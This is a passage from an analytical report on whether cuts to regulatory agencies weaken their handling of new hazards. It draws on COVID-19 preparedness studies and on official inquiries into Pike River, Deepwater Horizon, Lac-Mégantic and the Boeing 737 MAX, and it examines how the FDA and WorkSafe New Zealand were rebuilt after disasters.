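| Whole rapid response category | −0.34 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Number and training of epidemiologists | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The general quality of government was much more strongly correlated with fewer deaths than epidemic planning was. The last two correlations could easily be due to chance. Boyd and colleagues also found that the risk environment had the strongest link with lower mortality. This supports carry-over, because a labor inspectorate, a health agency and an AI regulator could all draw on an effective government.

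It's weaker support than it looks, however. Researchers scored the specific items from public documents, and a published emergency plan may be poor evidence that anyone can carry it out. Poor measurement would make specific capacity seem less important than it is. The table also compares all countries, from poorest to richest, and effective government is correlated with wealth, trust and lower inequality, any of which could save lives without a good regulator.

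Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries, a higher score on the 2021 index was associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects broad differences between richer and poorer states. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real association harder to detect, so their result doesn't show that preparedness is useless among rich countries. But it fits the earlier expectation that general capacity predicts performance less well among rich democracies.

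### Cuts to American health departments

Scores for whole countries don't show whether cuts worsened later performance. The United States made large cuts before the pandemic. *Filling the gaps* reports that full-time staff in local health departments fell 16 percent, from 162,200 in 2008 to 136,000 in 2019, and that state departments lost 12 percent. The country's total death toll can't show whether these losses caused more deaths, because there is no comparable country-wide case in which the United States kept its staff.

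Counties offer a better comparison because some had spent much more on health than others. *Past local government health spending was not correlated with COVID-19 control* (Lamba, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,775 counties and measured control partly by the number of days between a county's tenth case and the peak of its first outbreak. Counties that had spent more before 2020 did not gain control any sooner.

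This is weak evidence against the claim that a weakened agency handles a new hazard badly. The study covers only the first months, when much depended on when the virus reached a county and what the state's governor ordered. It also measures spending rather than staff losses, and a county may spend more because its people are sicker. Earlier research on familiar diseases had found that spending helped. In California between 2001 and 2009, each extra $10 per person was associated with about 9 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, according to *US local public health department spending between 2008 and 2016*. Both findings could be right if health departments are good at their routine work but no better than anyone else at the start of something new. Comparing counties by how many staff they had lost would be a more direct test.

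### The missing test of carry-over

Neither Bednar's papers nor these Covid-19 studies test whether a decline in one regulator predicts weakness in another. Bednar has published his scores, however, and they would allow a version of the test. For two agencies, A and B, a researcher could estimate

change in B's capacity over the next four years = a + b × (change in A's capacity over the last four years) + controls.

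If b is 0, a decline in agency A's score does not predict a later change in agency B's. If b is 0.25, B's score tends to fall by a quarter of a point after A's falls by 1 point. The controls should include B's own earlier trend, its policy field and how well its politics match the president's. Comparing pairs in the same department with pairs in different departments would show whether weakness spreads through shared offices. If two agencies always decline in the same year, a common cause such as a hiring freeze is more likely than one agency weakening the other.

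A study of labor inspectorates would first need a new score. Bednar notes that others can adapt his method to other tasks by choosing different occupations, so one could score OSHA and the mine safety agency on their inspectors. The score should count recent recruits separately, because otherwise a hiring freeze could look like an improvement.

The main obstacle is the small number of independent cases. The 261 agencies form almost 34,000 pairs, but they all face the same president and Congress at the same time, so a test for general decline in the state has at most 24 separate observations, one for each year. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 80 percent of the time takes about 120 observations. With 24, the correlation would have to be roughly 0.55 or more. The scores also changed too little over the period for Bednar to compare each agency with itself over time.

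Bednar's data lack large changes in capacity. Extending the scores past 2021 would let researchers study the large losses since 2025, but those losses mostly share one cause, so data from several countries would be better. Similar scores may be feasible elsewhere, since Bednar cites researchers who have already measured the capacity of Brazilian agencies from personnel records.

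## Disaster inquiries where a weakened regulator faced a changed hazard

Official inquiries can follow one agency from the loss of its staff to its first encounter with an unfamiliar hazard. Neither Bednar's scores nor the Covid-19 studies do this. The scores cover many agencies but few steep losses of capacity, and the studies mostly compare whole countries. The four inquiries below concern a coal mine in New Zealand, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, a railway in Quebec and an American airliner. In each case the regulator had lost staff, fallen behind its industry or left much of the checking to the firms, and the hazard had changed.

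### Pike River, 2010

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on New Zealand's South Island and killed 29 men. The regulator was the Department of Labour, whose inspectors covered almost every workplace in the country, so this case is the most relevant to the question about labor inspection. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012), made up of a judge, a consultant and Queensland's commissioner for mine safety, investigated the disaster.

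Until 1992 New Zealand had a specialist coal mines inspectorate. Its inspectors visited large mines weekly and small ones monthly, and no work could start until an inspector had approved the mine's plans. A new law then gave all employers a general duty to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe, and the government repealed the detailed mining rules. It issued new rules in 1999, but never the codes of practice that were meant to explain them. In 1998 it moved the mining inspectors into the Department of Labour. Ministers had put off the move a few years earlier, when inspectors and mining companies objected that it would harm safety. Several inspectors resigned, and only two made the move.

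The Royal Commission put the earlier group at 20 to 25 people, but in 1995 it included only three coal inspectors and three mining engineers. Most of the others dealt with quarries, oil and geothermal sites, or were managers and support staff, so describing the change as a fall from 25 to 2 exaggerates the loss. From 2001 the department had one or two mining inspectors for the whole country. Before the disaster, Michael Firmin was the only one on three occasions, once for 16 months. In early 2010 he and Kevin Poynter shared 969 sites, including 925 quarries and eight underground coal mines.

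In the year to June 1997, about a year before the move, inspectors visited each underground coal mine 8.7 times on average. By the late 2000s the department planned four visits a year to each mine. Each visit lasted between four and eight hours, so a large mine would get at most 32 hours of planned inspection a year. From 2009, nobody at the department could inspect a mine's electrical systems.

Managers knew about the shortage of inspectors. In February 2010 an internal steering group, which included both inspectors, warned senior managers that the potential for a catastrophe was "very real". The group wanted a third inspector, a post that paid at most about NZ$76,000, but senior managers refused.

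The department defended its allocation of inspectors by arguing that mining already had more inspection than any other sector. Two outside experts, Neil Gunningham and David Neal, later called the allocation reasonable for so small an industry. According to the Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform*, the department had 145 inspectors across all sectors, or 0.8 per 10,000 employees. That was lower than in any Australian state but about seven times the current American ratio, although the United States counts inspectors differently. Inspector density did not show the real shortage, which was that almost none of the department's inspectors could judge whether a coal mine was safe.

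Methane was an old danger, and the Pike River inquiry was New Zealand's twelfth commission of inquiry into a coal mining disaster. But the company, Pike River Coal, built and worked the mine in a new way. It had never run an underground coal mine. The only practical way in or out was a tunnel 2.3 kilometers long. The company cut coal with a powerful water jet, a method called hydro mining that releases a great deal of methane. Neither inspector had expertise in hydro mining, though another New Zealand mine already used it. The company also put the main ventilation fan underground, which nobody had done in a gassy coal mine.

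At his first inspection, in February 2007, Firmin learned of the plan to put the main fan underground, and it worried him. He had seen main fans underground in hard-rock tunnels but never in a coal mine. He checked other countries' regulations and thought that none prohibited it. He did not raise the matter in his letter to the company or seek expert advice. The Royal Commission found that the rules in the United States, Canada, Queensland and New South Wales either required main fans to be on the surface or were written on the assumption that they would be, which a colleague with the right experience could have told him. The fan failed in the explosion, and the ventilation system shut down.

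The inspectors also knew that the mine lacked a proper second exit. The official one was a 110-meter ladder climb up the ventilation shaft. Poynter told the mine's manager in April 2010 that this was unsuitable in an emergency. He didn't issue a notice to stop work, because a person could technically climb out and he feared that the company would win in court. In August he wrote to ask for a new exit "as soon as possible". The company started hydro mining in September anyway. On November 2, 17 days before the mine exploded, it gave him a plan to finish the exit by the middle of 2011.

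The inspectors did not know that, in the 48 days before the explosion, staff underground had reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times. They had no system for collecting such records, no training in how to audit them and no time to read them. In January 2010 Poynter had asked for three months of accident records, but he never got round to reading the 41 pages he received.

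The commission placed much of the blame on the company, which had forecast more than a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008. By the time of the explosion, the company had shipped 42,000 tonnes in total and was borrowing to keep operating. It had employed six mine managers in 26 months. Some workers bypassed the methane sensors that kept shutting down their machines. An insurance survey in July 2010 identified the risk of a gas explosion, but the board never saw the survey. The commission could not establish what ignited the gas.

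Vague regulations contributed too. When a former chief inspector phoned Poynter in 2008 to say that poor ventilation was causing small methane fires, Poynter decided he couldn't act because the regulations did not prescribe a method of ventilation. The commission thought he had misread them, since they required all practicable steps to supply fresh air. Codes of practice might have prevented this mistake, which a third inspector working from the same rules might have repeated. The department's strategy also favored industries with at least 100,000 workers, so mining was not a priority even though it had the third-highest injury rate.

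The commissioners still concluded that an effective regulator would probably have stopped hydro mining in September 2010. The second exit would probably have saved nobody, because the men died at once or very soon afterward. But the company planned to use that exit as a second air intake, so an order to build it first would have delayed the most dangerous work until the mine had better ventilation.

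This is the most specific evidence in any of the four inquiries that a stronger regulator could have prevented the disaster, though it is still a judgment about what might have happened. The old specialist inspectorate did not prevent an explosion that killed 19 men at the Strongman mine in 1967 or a fire that killed four at another mine in 1985.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. The industry had moved to a much harder kind of drilling, and its regulator, the US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), had not kept up. The MMS had not shrunk to a handful of people, as New Zealand's mining inspectorate had.

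In a 1997 paper, the Minerals Management Service described the rapid growth of activity in deep water, which it defined as more than 1,000 feet, and expected its technical and administrative workload to rise. In a later report, the agency estimated that Gulf oil production had reached 494 million barrels in 1999, after staying near 300 million a year for much of the decade, and attributed the increase to deep water.

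The agency did not build up its expertise to match. A staff paper for President Obama's commission of inquiry criticized the inspectors' outdated training, a shortage of resources and a cozy relationship with the oil industry, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology. The agency also relied heavily on technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, so the firms helped to write the rules that the government then enforced.

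The Macondo well lay under 5,000 feet of water and ran more than 13,000 feet below the seabed. Oil and gas at such depths are under very high pressure, and engineers have to repair a failed well from nearly a mile above it.

Before a rig leaves a well, the crew seals it with cement and checks the seal with a negative-pressure test. They lower the pressure inside the well and watch whether oil or gas flows in, which would mean that the seal leaks. This was the step that went most wrong on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew misread the result and carried on. No federal rule required the test or explained how to do it. The agency did have to approve BP's request to place a cement plug unusually deep, and an official approved it in less than 90 minutes. Researchers had also warned the agency several times about blowout preventers, the heavy valves that are supposed to close off a well in an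 emergency.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the spill's immediate causes to a series of mistakes by BP, which was in charge of the well; Halliburton, which supplied the cement; and Transocean, which owned the rig. The commissioners thought the mistakes serious enough to cast doubt on safety practices across the industry. They also held the government responsible, and co-chair Bob Graham said its regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (quoted in KUNC, 2011). The commissioners wanted the safety office to pay enough to attract top technical staff, but they thought the most crucial change had to come from the industry's own safety culture.

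The government's other aims may have mattered too. The MMS collected the government's income from the wells it regulated, and in 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. But Carrigan, whose research on offshore drilling is described earlier, found that conflicting goals alone did not cause the failure.

It's harder here than at Pike River to say what a stronger regulator would have done differently. Extra inspectors would probably have made little difference, since an inspector is rarely on the rig when the crew reads a pressure test. An agency with more deepwater engineers might have written a rule on how to do the test and when to stop. Rule writers can therefore matter more than inspectors when a hazard is new. OSHA has recently lost rule writers faster than enforcement staff.

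### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

Shortly before one in the morning on July 6, 2013, a parked train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil began to roll toward the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It derailed in the town center and exploded, killing 47 people. The train belonged to the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), and the regulator was Transport Canada, the federal transport ministry.

Canada began requiring each railway in 2001 to run a safety management system, its own written process for finding and reducing risks. Inspectors still checked tracks and trains, but the ministry, Transport Canada, also had to audit whether each railway's system worked, which takes different skills. Canada's Auditor General reported in late 2013 that the ministry had completed only 26 percent of the audits it had planned over three years. It had about 10 qualified auditors and estimated that it needed 20.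 Transport Canada lists 11 recommendations from the Auditor General's report, including one to finish reforms that two reviews had proposed in 2007 and 2008.

Crude oil shipments on Canadian railways rose from about 500 carloads in 2009 to about 160,000 in 2013 because producers lacked pipelines, according to Insurance Journal's *Canada Railway Audit ‘Inadequate’ before Lac-Mégantic Disaster* (2014). Trains that had once carried mixed freight now pulled long lines of tank cars through small towns.

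The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* explains how the accident happened:

1. The engineer parked the train for the night on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from the town. He set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two cars, and left the lead locomotive running to power the air brakes.
2. He tested the hand brakes with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so he did not notice that the hand brakes could not hold the train by themselves. They would have needed to be set on at least 17 cars, and possibly 26.
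3. The lead locomotive caught fire because of a poor repair some months earlier. Firefighters put the fire out and, following the railway's instructions, left the engine off.
4. With no engine running, air leaked from the brakes until the train began to move. It reached 65 miles an hour.

Transport Canada's Quebec office had marked the railway, MMA, as higher-risk and inspected it more often, according to the Safety Board, but the same faults kept coming back, including badly secured trains. The railway wrote its safety management system in 2002, but the Quebec office did not audit it until 2010. Headquarters in Ottawa did not know how weak the regional oversight was. The Board's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* criticizes the ministry for not overseeing the railway adequately when it knew that operations had changed significantly. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the Board, said the ministry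 knew of some of the problems but "the follow-up wasn't always there", according to AJOT's *Canada didn't audit railway adequately before disaster*.

The Canadian Press reported in *Lax safety, infrequent audits among 18 factors that led to Lac-Megantic disaster* that the Board found 18 causes and contributing factors. The railway skimped on maintenance and trained its employees poorly. The shipper's documents understated how volatile the oil was, and the tank cars were of an old type that ruptured easily. Transport Canada had let the railway run trains with one-person crews, but the Board could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. The rules were also partly at fault because they required a "sufficient" number of hand brakes without giving a figure. Thomas pointed out in *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster* that no rule required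 chocks or another physical barrier to stop a parked train from rolling.

Lac-Mégantic is only partly a case of a regulator failing to understand something new. Trains have run away since the first railways, and Transport Canada's inspectors had already found this company's trains badly secured, but carrying oil made the consequences of a runaway worse. The ministry could have made the new cargo much less dangerous by dealing with the poor securing, and it would have had a stronger reason to do so if it had thought harder about the oil.

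### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Two inquiries examined how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the plane. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019. The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives published the final report of its investigation in 2020.

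The FAA has relied for decades on manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. It used to appoint these people itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under the arrangement Boeing began using in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing organization of about 1,500 people. This was deliberate policy, as Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

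The new hazard was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed maneuvers, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

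The review panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. Nobody at the agency had evaluated it as a complete system. FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special review, because Boeing was using the tail in a way it had not before.

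The FAA didn't know partly because Boeing withheld information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, but the company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four. According to the House committee, several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew of the result, and none told the agency. A larger FAA office might not have learned of it either, though engineers who reported to the FAA would have had more reason to pass it on.

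After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came before the fix was ready. Lack of capacity does not explain this decision, because the officials who made it understood the danger.

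The House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. The panel saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who did the FAA's work, and it recommended that the FAA check whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists. Indonesian accident investigators also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the first plane that crashed, and that the airline's maintenance and the crew's response were poor.

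### How far the four cases support the claim

The inquiries support, to varying degrees, the second of the three claims, that a weakened agency handles a new hazard in its own field badly. Only at Pike River had the regulator lost most of its specialists. The MMS and Transport Canada had too few people for work that had grown or changed, which resembles Hacker's policy drift. The FAA was still a large and respected agency, but it had delegated much of the checking. Only the FAA's case involved a new function, MCAS. The other three disasters involved old dangers made worse by a new design, greater depth or a more flammable cargo.

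Regulators failed to act more often than they failed to notice. Firmin worried about the fan, Poynter knew about the exit, the MMS expected the deepwater boom and Quebec's inspectors had found badly secured trains. The regulator was largely unaware of the danger only in the case of MCAS, before the first crash. Small or outmatched agencies may find it hard to act on what they notice. They need time to build a case, expertise to argue with a company's engineers and confidence that managers and courts will back a stop order, and a staffing count would measure little of this.

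The inquiries may also make the regulators look worse than they were, because investigators know that a disaster followed. Hindsight may partly explain why two reviews of Pike River disagreed. Gunningham and Neal worked from the department's files, without access to the company's managers or to documents produced after the disaster, and judged the inspectors' approach appropriate. The commission also had the company's records, with their many methane reports, and reached the opposite view. But part of its objection was that the inspectors should have been looking at those records all along, and that criticism does not depend on hindsight. One of the commissioners also ran mine safety in Queensland, the system that the commission held up as a model, so he was well qualified but perhaps not neutral.

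The operators' failings were large in all four cases, and comparisons with other operations give some evidence of how much they mattered. The Spring Creek mine also used hydro mining under the same two inspectors and did not explode. Other companies drilled deep wells in the Gulf under the same MMS without a disaster on this scale. So a weak regulator was not enough to cause these disasters. But regulators exist largely because some firms manage danger badly, and a weak regulator does the most harm when it oversees one of them.

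The main limitation is still selection on the outcome, which is especially hard to overcome because disasters are rare. In an invented example, an industry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year under a strong regulator and a 3 in 1,000 chance under a weak one. Over 20 years, the chance is about 2 percent under the strong regulator and 6 percent under the weak one. The weak regulator's industry faces three times the risk, yet 94 percent of weak regulators would get through the 20 years without a catastrophe, and their governments could reasonably believe that the cuts had done no harm. A researcher would need to follow nearly 400 regulators of each kind for the whole period to detect the difference reliably, so four inquiries are too few.

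Pike River also offers a little mixed evidence on carry-over. Within the Department of Labour, the mining and general inspectorates declined together. An advisory committee found that the department's inspectors fell from 1.2 per 10,000 employees in 2001 to 0.8 in 2004, and the government abolished the committee in 2009. Weakness spread through a merger that left the mining inspectors dependent on regional travel budgets and on managers who didn't understand mining. Firmin once could not get permission for trips his inspections required. This fits the expectation that a new or specialist task suffers when a government gives it to an agency that is already short of staff.

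The state oversaw the mine's environmental effects carefully, though it oversaw the miners' safety poorly. The mine lay mostly under a national park, so the company also needed permission from the Department of Conservation, which spent six years assessing the environmental effects, set detailed conditions and then met the company regularly to check on them. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Conservation had done its job.

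## Cases where safety held or lost capacity was rebuilt

Disaster inquiries leave out industries that governments deregulated without a disaster, and regulators that lost capacity and recovered it. American airlines and nuclear power plants went through major deregulation without becoming less safe. The United States strengthened its drug regulator after the thalidomide scandal, and New Zealand replaced its workplace inspectorate after the Pike River mine disaster.

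### Free fares, regulated safety

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes U.S. airlines could fly and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out these controls but left safety regulation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Critics feared that airlines would cut back on maintenance and training to make up for lower fares.

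In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) reviewed the first decade of evidence on airline deregulation. Large airlines' accident rates after 1977 closely followed the trend she fitted to their rates from 1955 to 1977, although the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly higher than predicted. Airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

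Falling accident rates alone prove little, because planes and navigation were improving anyway and safety might have improved faster under the old rules. The causes of accidents are better evidence. If airlines had skimped, accidents from equipment failure and pilot error should have fallen less than others. In a study that Rose describes, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, more than accidents overall, and those that began with pilot error fell at least as much as the average. Another study followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation the airlines left more time between shop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

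Air traffic control did lose staff in these years, because the government fired most of the controllers who went on strike in 1981. Accidents caused by controllers' errors still fell at least as much as the average. But the FAA restricted flights at the busiest airports while it trained replacements, so the remaining controllers had fewer planes to handle. Few regulators can reduce their workload like this when they lose staff. For example, OSHA cannot close factories until it hires more inspectors.

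Passengers on the new airlines had a 1 in 870,000 risk of dying per flight in 1979–86, against 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines. The new airlines' figure is based on only three accidents that killed passengers, one each at three of the 19 airlines. Most studies that counted all accidents, which are much more common than fatal ones, found the new airlines no worse.

Competition could also harm safety by cutting profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, which covers 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. She estimated that an airline whose operating margin rose from 5 to 10 percent would have about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link was weaker at the largest airlines, and Rose suggests closer FAA oversight as one reason. If so, safety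 regulation helps explain why deregulation did so little harm.

The safety record of the small commuter airlines that took over many routes to small towns supports this explanation. In 1978, the year Congress deregulated the airlines, the FAA tightened its rules on commuter pilots' qualifications, crew training and maintenance. Commuter passengers' death rate was less than half as high in 1979–85 as in 1970–78. Better aircraft may have contributed, but most of the drop was in deaths from accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed.

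*Airline Safety*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, uses the longer record to argue that critics of deregulation were badly wrong. American carriers had 46 fatal accidents in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in the ten years before the paper was written, around 2015. This is a fair argument against controlling fares in the name of safety, but it doesn't support shrinking the FAA, which regulated safety throughout.

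### Reactors under new owners

In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices instead of regulated ones. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

Unlike the airline studies, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) had a comparison group, because the other half of the reactors stayed with their utilities. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the rest. If, to use invented numbers, safety incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 9 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be 2 fewer incidents a year, the difference between the drops of 4 and 2.

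Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She argues that owners who sell at market prices have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that shuts down earns nothing, while a regulated utility may recover some of the cost of a shutdown from its customers.

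The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the sales. This assumption would be wrong if utilities tended to sell reactors after a bad run, since those reactors would probably have improved anyway. Incident counts are also weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown, which is too rare to measure in a few years of data. Still, Hausman's result is good evidence against a large decline in everyday safety.

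In both the airline and nuclear industries, the government removed economic rules, which govern prices and who may compete, but kept the safety regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw reactors whether or not they changed hands. The safety record of deregulated airlines and reactors therefore isn't evidence of what happens when a government weakens the safety regulator itself. It does show that "deregulation" is too broad a category to predict harm, since a count of repealed rules would treat ending airfare controls the same as abandoning mine inspections.

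### Drug regulation after thalidomide

In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically unless the agency objected within a set time, initially 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA a month earlier, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete and asked for more evidence, including on reports of nerve damage. The drug was still not on sale in the United States in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thousands of babies elsewhere were born with malformed limbs. At least 17 American babies were also affected, because the company had supplied the drug to American doctors for what it called trials, which the law hardly restricted.

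The FDA therefore handled a new danger well. It had only a few doctors to review new drugs, but it could delay a sale, and it had an expert willing to do so. The inspectors at Pike River also noticed danger, but Poynter would have had to stop a mine that was already operating, whereas a drug company had to satisfy Kelsey before it could start selling.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had been greatly weakened by the time a newspaper reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Researchers had to get patients' consent for most drug trials.

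The FDA's staff more than doubled during the 1960s, but thalidomide doesn't explain all of this growth. A citizens' committee had recommended a substantial expansion in 1955, and the agency was already growing before the scandal.

Carrying out the new duties took much longer than enacting them. Congress also required evidence of effectiveness for the drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency began that review in 1966, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, and was still finishing it in the 1980s. The agency found about a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective. Critics have long argued that the stricter rules delayed useful drugs. But Congress has kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, so the gain in legal powers has lasted.

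### New Zealand's replacement inspectorate

New Zealand started from a worse position, because the Pike River mine disaster had exposed the regulator's weakness. After the Royal Commission reported in 2012, an independent taskforce recommended a separate safety agency with 1.07 frontline inspectors per 10,000 workers. WorkSafe New Zealand opened on December 16, 2013. Its *Annual Report 2013* (2014) describes the previous regulator as "running on empty" for many years.

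The agency made recruitment a priority, and by mid-2014 it had 137 general inspectors and 14 specialists for mines, oil and gas, and other sites where a failure could be catastrophic. It planned to have 200 inspectors by 2016. The specialists far outnumbered the two mining inspectors of 2010, but the total of 151 was hardly more than the old department's 145.

WorkSafe's total staff then grew much faster than its inspectorate. Full-time-equivalent staff rose 72 percent, from 383 in June 2014 to 657 in June 2021, according to the *WorkSafe New Zealand Strategic Baseline Review* (2022), which consultants prepared for the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), the agency's monitor. About a quarter of the increase went to corporate functions such as information technology and personnel. In 2021 the agency had about 170 inspectors, according to the news site BusinessDesk, or roughly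 13 percent more than in 2014.

The table adds the agency's own later figures, including those in WorkSafe New Zealand's *Quarterly Performance Report* (2026).

| Date | Total staff | Inspectors | Inspectors per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | 0.84 |
| June 2014 | 383 | 151 | – |
| June 2021 | 657 | about 170 | – |
| June 2023 | 748 | – | 0.68 |
| June 2025 | 555 | 193 | 0.66 |
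| June 2026 | 646 | 213 | 0.74 |

The 2026 figures are not fully comparable with earlier ones, because WorkSafe changed its definition of an inspector in October 2025 and revised how it counts total staff. The new agency still has fewer inspectors per worker than the country had in 2013, when the taskforce found that number too low. The workforce grew faster than the number of inspectors, as also happened with OSHA.

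Another 47 inspectors were in training in June 2026. If all of them qualify and nobody leaves, the ratio will rise to about 0.90 and exceed its 2013 level for the first time in the table. Reaching the taskforce's 1.07 would take about 308 inspectors, 95 more than WorkSafe had.

WorkSafe New Zealand's staff fell from 748 to 555 in two years, a steeper fall than OSHA's recent losses, which shows how quickly a government can lose capacity it has rebuilt. WorkSafe's spending had outgrown its funding, and in late 2023 it cut posts to stay within its budget. It protected inspectors and investigators, but warned the incoming minister that it "may be limited in its ability to respond to sizeable new challenges". A second restructuring paused recruitment, and WorkSafe ended the 2024/25 financial year with NZ$27.7 million unspent and 120 of its 675 planned posts empty. As at OSHA, the budget was a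 poor guide to how many staff had left.

WorkSafe New Zealand's main loss was staff other than inspectors. A critical statement published by Scoop in June 2025 lists health specialists, researchers, evaluators and legal staff among the lost jobs. An agency needs these people to recognize a hazard that its inspectors have not seen before. WorkSafe is now adding 17 posts, partly for data and the design of new interventions, and plans for 650 people in 2026/27, including 250 inspectors and trainees. That would keep the past year's recovery but not return the agency to its 2023 size.

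WorkSafe has more inspectors but isn't yet doing more inspections. In the year to June 2026, it completed 12,828 workplace assessments, 3 percent fewer than the year before, and issued 13 percent fewer improvement notices, which order a firm to fix a problem. New inspectors need time to learn, but policy has also changed. According to InfrastructureNews' *Yes minister, and selective hearing* (2026), a government directive is shifting the agency from prosecution to support.

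It is hard to tell whether the new regulator made work safer. By 2020, deaths at work were 33 percent below their 2008–10 level, beating the government's 25 percent target. But WorkSafe's first annual report gives provisional counts of 73 deaths in 2008, 72 in 2009 and 89 in 2010, then 53 in 2012 and 55 in 2013. The 2012–13 average was already 31 percent below the 2008–10 average, and WorkSafe existed for only the last two weeks of 2013. Part of this drop reflects the 29 Pike River deaths in the baseline. Employers may also have become more careful after the disaster, before WorkSafe was set up.

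The rebuilt agency, WorkSafe, did not prevent another disaster. In December 2019 the volcano Whakaari/White Island erupted, killing 22 of the 47 tourists and guides on it. New Zealand's rules for adventure tourism relied on private auditors to check operators' safety. According to the 2022 review, WorkSafe lacked the resources to review how those auditors accredited firms. The eruption investigation took up about 40 percent of the agency's investigators in 2019/20. The number of new investigations fell from about 130 a month in 2013/14 to about 20 a month in 2020/21, though the agency attributes much of that to stricter selection and to recording some cases differently.

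### From disaster to working regulator

A skeptic could object that these governments rebuilt only after people had died, and then took years, and the dates largely support this. The table's counts start in November 1961, when thalidomide's German maker withdrew the drug, and in November 2010, when the Pike River mine exploded.

| Step | Date | Time since the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the new drug law | October 1962 | 11 months |
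| FDA begins reviewing older drugs | 1966 | about 4½ years |
| Royal Commission reports on Pike River | October 2012 | 23 months |
| WorkSafe opens | December 2013 | 37 months |
| New Zealand's new safety law takes effect | April 2016 | 5 years 5 months |

Congress acted faster partly because it already had a bill and an agency that could apply it. New Zealand first had to find out what had gone wrong with its regulator, and the inquiry alone took twice as long as the whole American reform. Weakening a regulator may therefore make recovery from a disaster slower as well as making a disaster more likely. Two cases can't establish this, and both ended in rebuilding. Including disasters that led to a report but no new staff would make the typical lag longer.

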